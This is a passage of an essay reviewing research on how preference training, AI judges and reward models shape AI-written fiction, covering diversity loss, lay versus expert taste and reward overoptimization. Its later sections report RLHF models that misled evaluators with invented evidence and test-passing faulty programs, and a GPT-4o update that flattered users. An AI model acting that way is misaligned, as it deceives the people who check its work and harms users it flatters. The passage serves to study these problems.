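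Training on too few examples can move a model further from the human level. On an American social survey, the one model that had started near that level rose to an R of 2.22 before falling back toward it. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

The researchers also proved a general limit on the difference:

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL(people, model)

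If the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's is 0.01, the two values of C can differ by at most 0.1. This limit is useful for a survey question with a few possible answers, but much less useful for stories, because the divergence adds up over every token. An average divergence of 0.01 per token would total 3 over a 300-token story. The limit would then be about 1.7, which has no effect because C can't exceed 1.

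Fiction therefore has to be tested separately, and the SFT models that Chung and colleagues trained on Reddit stories come close to such a test. Their stories were more varied than the commercial models' but less varied than the Reddit writers'. Part of that shortfall probably came from sampling settings that excluded unlikely words. Olmo 3, by contrast, was trained during SFT to imitate two AI models, and its stories became much more alike. The two experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that variety after SFT depends heavily on who wrote the training examples. Fine-tuning on an author's books likewise replaced most of GPT-4o's default style without any new votes.

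In the Reddit experiment, the SFT models, which were trained by imitation alone, had the lowest predicted upvote scores, and preference training raised the scores. A developer who dropped preference data to keep stories varied might end up with stories that fewer people wanted to read.

### Training stories against an AI judge

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained the small open model Qwen3.5-9B with rewards from an AI judge, using 1,388 prompts derived from published short stories. For each prompt, the model wrote five stories, and Gemini 3 Flash scored them against a detailed rubric. A story could earn up to 100 points for qualities such as pacing, character and a distinctive voice, and lose up to 151 for faults such as stock phrases, over-explanation and predictable plots.

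After adjustments for length and repetition, training compares each story's reward with those of the other four:

A_i = (r_i − average of the five) / standard deviation of the five

Training makes a story more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. The published story joins the group as a sixth text, with at most 40% of the usual weight. It gives the model a better example to move towards when its own five attempts get similar scores.

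When the researchers optimised models for the rubric's positive qualities, the prose became systematically overwrought, so they added a deduction for that fault. The excess came from an AI judge's reward, and no reader had voted for it. The way a developer defines good writing can therefore create a habit, even if each quality in the definition sounds sensible.

Human readers confirmed part of the improvement. In a blind comparison, they preferred the trained model to the original Qwen3.5-9B, and their comments most often praised its atmosphere, voice and scenes. They saw little difference between the trained model and Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times the size. Gemini 3 Flash, which had also supplied the training rewards, rated the trained model 134 Elo points above the larger one, equivalent on the usual scale to winning about 68% of comparisons. Gemini seems to have overestimated the improvement.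 The readers compared complete systems, so their preference doesn't separate the effect of Gemini's rewards from that of the published stories.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, obtained a similar result for long-form writing in general. They began with models already trained on writing examples and had an AI judge compare each new text with a reference text. When the model won, the next reference was slightly stronger. Doubling the examples from 12,000 to 24,000 left the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's average benchmark score at about 82, but training with the judge raised it to 84.5. People who compared answers to 100 requests also chose the new models' texts more often than those of the best models trained only on examples. Training with a different judge worked about as well, so the improvement probably didn't depend on the biases of one judge, although AI judges may share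 biases.

This result suggests that imitation isn't responsible for all the gains or faults in a model's writing. In Olmo 3, an AI judge's approval rose mostly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when the model learns to imitate examples. Here, more imitation had stopped helping, but a reward for winning comparisons still helped. However, most of the requests weren't for fiction, and better long-form writing could simply mean better organised reports.

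### Effects on sameness, accessibility and sentimentality

How similar the stories were depended on both how the votes were weighted and where the examples came from. The Reddit models' stories stayed fairly varied while the models learned from ordinary readers' choices, so a developer who wants more varied stories has options besides replacing those readers.

The evidence on accessibility is indirect. Professional editors cut explanation and cliché, the POLARIS rubric deducts points for both, and human readers preferred the results. But their preference doesn't show how often a narrator still states the theme, or whether the new texts are harder to read. The expert reward might have made some texts more accessible, since removing ornament can make a paragraph plainer.

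None of these researchers set out to measure sentimentality. Editors may dislike forced emotion, but the revision about the father kept its tender ending. Researchers could easily run the emotion classifier from *Narrative Flattening* on stories from before and after any of these interventions.

A more decisive experiment would train two copies of one model on the same pairs of stories, one on lay readers' choices and the other on experts'. If the lay copy explained its themes more often and reconciled more of its characters, lay readers' taste would be the likely cause, because nothing else would differ. In the study of imitated authors, both groups judged the same excerpts, but the few hundred pairs may be too few for this experiment, since Chakrabarty and colleagues needed 1,000 edited paragraphs just to train their reward model.

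## Whether lay approval is the wrong target

Even if an experiment proved that lay taste shapes AI fiction, it wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the fiction, because that depends on what people want the stories to do.

### The case for pleasing readers

Most readers are lay readers, and enjoyment is much of what a story is for. A gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper doesn't mislead its reader and takes a few minutes to read. If she prefers it to a more demanding story by a trained writer, a developer who trains on her choice does not clearly wrong anyone.

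Experts' approval is a proxy too. The experts recruited by Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed only moderately, and part of their agreement may reflect conventions they learned in similar writing programmes. A developer who replaced lay raters with such experts would still be training on one group's approval, and would need a reason for preferring that group's judgment.

Lay approval might be the wrong target if lay readers would come to agree with experts after reading more, or more slowly. In that case, when experts dislike neatly explained endings, we would expect lay readers to grow bored with them later. If lay readers still enjoyed such endings after a hundred stories, the experts' objection would reflect a difference in taste rather than an error in lay judgment.

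However, the case for lay approval doesn't justify how current models write. Many of the votes used to train a chatbot are about answers other than creative writing, and lay readers chose GPT-4o's text more often after it was fine-tuned on novelists' books, which removed most of its default style. So someone who wants developers to give readers the stories they like best also has reason to object to that style.

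### What a vote leaves out

A vote can differ from what people want for three reasons, and hiring experts would help with only the first, the rater's lack of expertise. A lay rater may not notice that an image is a cliché or that a scene copies many others, but an expert probably would.

A second difficulty is that a rater typically reads two short texts once and picks one, sometimes without having had any preference beforehand. Lambert writes in Interconnects that good writing is something "you have to sit in to appreciate". A tidy last line that pleases at first may seem glib on rereading, and readers who welcome a narrator's habit of explaining for a page may tire of it over three hundred. Experts face the same difficulty when they judge short passages quickly.

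The third is the difference between one good story and a varied body of stories. Even a rater with literary training can't tell from a single pair whether the better story resembles thousands of others.

### Better stories that resemble each other

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) measured this third difference in an experiment with 293 writers. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Ninety-five worked without AI, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. After exclusions, 3,519 evaluations remained.

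Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and ratings for usefulness, which included the chance that a publisher would develop the story, by 9.0%. Readers also found these stories better written and more enjoyable, though not funnier. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on a test of creative thinking, in which they named ten words as different from each other as possible. Ratings of how well their stories were written rose by up to 26.6%, while the highest scorers gained little.

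The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points for writers who could ask for one AI idea and by 0.72 for those who could ask for five. The unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so these rises equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) describes these percentages as the rise in similarity itself, which makes the effect sound much larger than it was.

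Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories. The experiment shows that readers can rate individual stories higher while the collection as a whole becomes less varied. It didn't test preference training directly, because nobody trained a model on the ratings.

Later studies mostly found the same loss. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that working with AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.66 excluding one outlier. Wan and Kalman suspected that this happened because every writer got ideas from the same prompt. They instead had GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten invented people, such as a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and offered those plots to writers. The finished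 stories were about as varied as unaided ones, but with only 97 stories, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how the loss depends on the number of people who use AI. Their measure is the average difference between two texts picked at random:

diversity = (1 − x)² × D_H + x² × D_A + 2x(1 − x) × D_HA

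Here x is the share of writers who use AI. D_H is the average difference between two unaided texts, D_A the difference between two texts written with AI, and D_HA the difference between one of each. If D_H is 1, D_A is 0.4 and D_HA is 0.95, diversity falls by 4% when a fifth of writers use AI, by about 18% when half do, and by 60% when everyone does. The loss could therefore be hard to notice until most writers had adopted the same model. If texts written with AI differed more from unaided texts than unaided texts differ from each other (D_HA > D_H), the first users would increase diversity.

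In the experiment, people wrote stories of three to five sentences that had to include three given words. When everyone shared one model, average quality rose and diversity fell as more people used it. Diversity fell less when people wrote the final text themselves. Using five models and many personas mostly prevented the loss of diversity, so a developer could protect diversity without changing whose votes it trains on.

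### Pushing a proxy too far

Even if lay approval is the right goal, a developer can optimize for it too much, because the model trains on a reward model's estimate of approval rather than on approval itself. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures this effect in language models.

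Collecting enough human votes would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the public and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one.

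As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the true reward rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the true reward, R:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In these formulas, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α is the initial benefit of optimizing, and β (unrelated to the penalty in RLHF) is how quickly that benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true reward would peak at 1.0 when the proxy chose among about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, the true reward would fall to about 0.66, even though the proxy would give the chosen answer a higher score.

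Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better within the data, the proxy would learn to reward length and would go on rewarding it long after extra length had stopped helping. The same could happen with qualities of fiction such as sensory detail, and Rajendhran and colleagues' stories did become overwrought under an AI judge's rewards. Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the true reward plus ordinary independent noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher true reward on average, though the gain would be smaller than the score suggested.

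More data and larger proxy models reduced the problem. A KL penalty didn't improve the true reward reached at a given distance from the starting model and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods like DPO, using GPT-4's choices in place of the true reward. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

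Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the number of votes. In their simplified model, no method can improve the true reward by more than this:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimization. The logarithm grows slowly, so with p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 38%. A curve of this shape closely fitted the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs.

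These studies all measure the gap between a proxy and the judge who supplied its labels. Gao and colleagues say their experiment doesn't cover a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. More votes would help a reward model predict lay readers' choices, but they wouldn't bring hurried choices any closer to the ones readers would make after careful thought.

### Persuasive answers that are wrong

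Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured that second gap on two tasks with known answers: answering questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, and writing short programs. For the questions, they trained one model on a reward learned from public chat-arena votes and another on one learned from people's judgements of similar answers. For the programs, they based the reward on only the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly rely on a few simple tests. Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

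| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, chat-arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

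The result for chat-arena votes shows that training on ordinary users' approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. But lack of expertise doesn't explain why the evaluators accepted more wrong answers. Most of the people who judged answers to the questions were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the people who judged the programs were students with Python experience. The correct answers to the questions came from people who had read without a time limit, so the experiment mainly compares hurried judgement with careful judgement. Hurry isn't the whole cause, though, since the second reward also came from people without a time limit.

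### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI also had to choose between quick approval and slower judgement when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers had doubts but no measurements to support them, because OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

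The update reached all users on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. In its first statement, which a user reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since said it will block a launch over the model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

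*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people who talked to an agreeable model became more extreme and more certain in their views. They also rated its answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. A user's approval can therefore rise along with a harm the user doesn't notice.

Researchers disagree about whether preference training is the main source of flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that optimization increases flattery when flattering answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that in three public datasets, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

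In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and a smaller open model, SmolLM3. Their three tests covered abandoning a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and reassuring people who ask for advice. On average, the models were already about as sycophantic after SFT as at the end of training. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later rise came during RLVR, which relies on automatic checks instead of votes. Olmo 3 echoed users' opinions 79.6% of the time after SFT, 81.8% after DPO and 93.5% after RLVR.

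These results weaken the case against preference training, but they don't rule out lay raters as a source of flattery and sameness. Olmo 3 could have learned both by imitating models that developers had trained on human preferences.

### A story has no answer key

Because Wen and colleagues knew which answers were correct, they could show that people had approved wrong ones. A reader can be wrong about whether a program works, but she can't be wrong in the same way about whether she enjoyed a story. If lay readers approve of an ending and experts don't, no test can prove either group right.

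The possible harm differs too. A flattering answer may lead someone to act on a bad plan, while a consoling story about a baker seldom has such consequences. In fiction, following approval is more likely to narrow the range of stories available than to harm any one reader.

The analogy does hold for changes in a single person's judgement. People liked the GPT-4o update in a brief test and complained within days, and a story could lose its appeal in the same way. Researchers could check this with lay readers alone, by having them choose between stories as usual and asking a month later which ones they remember and would read again. If the later answers matched the first choices, quick approval would be a good proxy for lasting approval. If they favoured the stories that experts had preferred, there would be some reason to trust the experts' judgement over the lay vote. A similar test could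 give readers twenty stories by one model and ask whether they wanted another.

### Two accounts of dull prose

The essayist Gwern makes the harshest case against the chatbot style in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*. He argues that writers who mock ChatGPT's prose are judging a model its developer deliberately made boring, through RLHF and other tuning for commercial use, so a bad story from it shows only the least the underlying model can do. As evidence, he points to fiction GPT-3 wrote in June 2020, which he thinks still reads well even though GPT-4 is far better at programming. He also cites chatbots' habit of rhyming when asked for unrhymed verse, which he blames partly on RLHF or raters' biases and partly on how models split words into pieces.

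Later experiments support Gwern's view that the default style hides much of what a model can do. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on novelists' books produced very different prose, and asking for several stories at once restored some variety. His explanation is weaker, because he offers no measurements and, in Olmo 3, imitation removed more variety than preference training did. The loss also need not be deliberate, since the mathematics of RLHF exaggerates small preferences. Someone who picks out the best passages from a base model is also applying their own taste, and Lambert agrees that base models can write well but says they do so unreliably.

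Gwern's most useful objection to lay approval as a target concerns length. He finds even good chatbot prose exhausting because the punchy contrasts never stop. A sharp contrast may well help a paragraph win against another paragraph, but a whole chapter of them could still tire a reader. This is only one reader's impression, but researchers could test it by asking people to judge the same style at several lengths.

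Lambert makes two complaints that call for different remedies. He objects to tuning for the average user, and if he is right, the votes are moving prose in the wrong direction. He also says that style has too little influence on training, because it is hard to measure and competes with rewards for clarity, honesty and helpfulness. If that is true, votes about style hardly affect the prose, and giving them more weight might improve it even if the voters were lay readers.

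He also doubts that the market will pay for better writing. His example is GPT-4.5, which reportedly wrote slightly better prose but was slow and expensive, so OpenAI soon withdrew it. He thinks no company would give up skill at mathematics or coding for a small gain in style. This may explain why developers neglect fiction, but it doesn't show that lay readers' taste is at fault.

Lambert thinks good writing depends on voice and clear opinions, and he suggests that a model would need a strong personality to produce it. That standard suits an essayist better than a novelist, since many stories leave the author's opinions out. The fine-tuned model's imitation of Han Kang, which readers strongly preferred, contains no stated opinions. Lambert's dislike of the usual chatbot manner, which he calls "a bit cringe", is itself a preference, though a well-informed one.

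He also concedes that literary prose would be worse than plain text for most of his own uses of AI. The average user's preferences may therefore be right for summaries and instructions, and a developer's mistake may be applying them to stories as well.

### More than one reward

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". A reader who wants comfort at bedtime and one who wants to be disturbed could both be good judges of what they like, but an average of their votes might suit neither.

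Suppose that 60% of readers always prefer the bear story to end with friendship and 40% always prefer the sand in its fur. At β = 0.1, a perfectly trained model would write the friendship ending about 98% of the time, so about 60% of readers would get the ending they prefer. A model that wrote the endings in proportion to the votes would satisfy only 52%. The exaggeration that critics dislike therefore raises average approval when everyone has to share one model. With a separate reward for each group, though, nearly everyone could get the ending they prefer. That should appeal both to people who think approval is the right target and to people who want more variety.

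Separate rewards would work only if the raters really had different tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people may agree about an answer and still rate it differently because they understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. With stories, "better" might mean more moving to one person and more original to another. If raters disagree for that reason, the developer should first ask a clearer question. Rewards could also vary by genre, so that votes on children's stories didn't affect the reward for horror.

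Tailoring a model to individual readers risks pandering to each of them, which averaging preferences across readers partly avoids. OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made its flattery worse. A model that learned one reader's taste in endings might give her the same ending every time, and her votes would reinforce the pattern.
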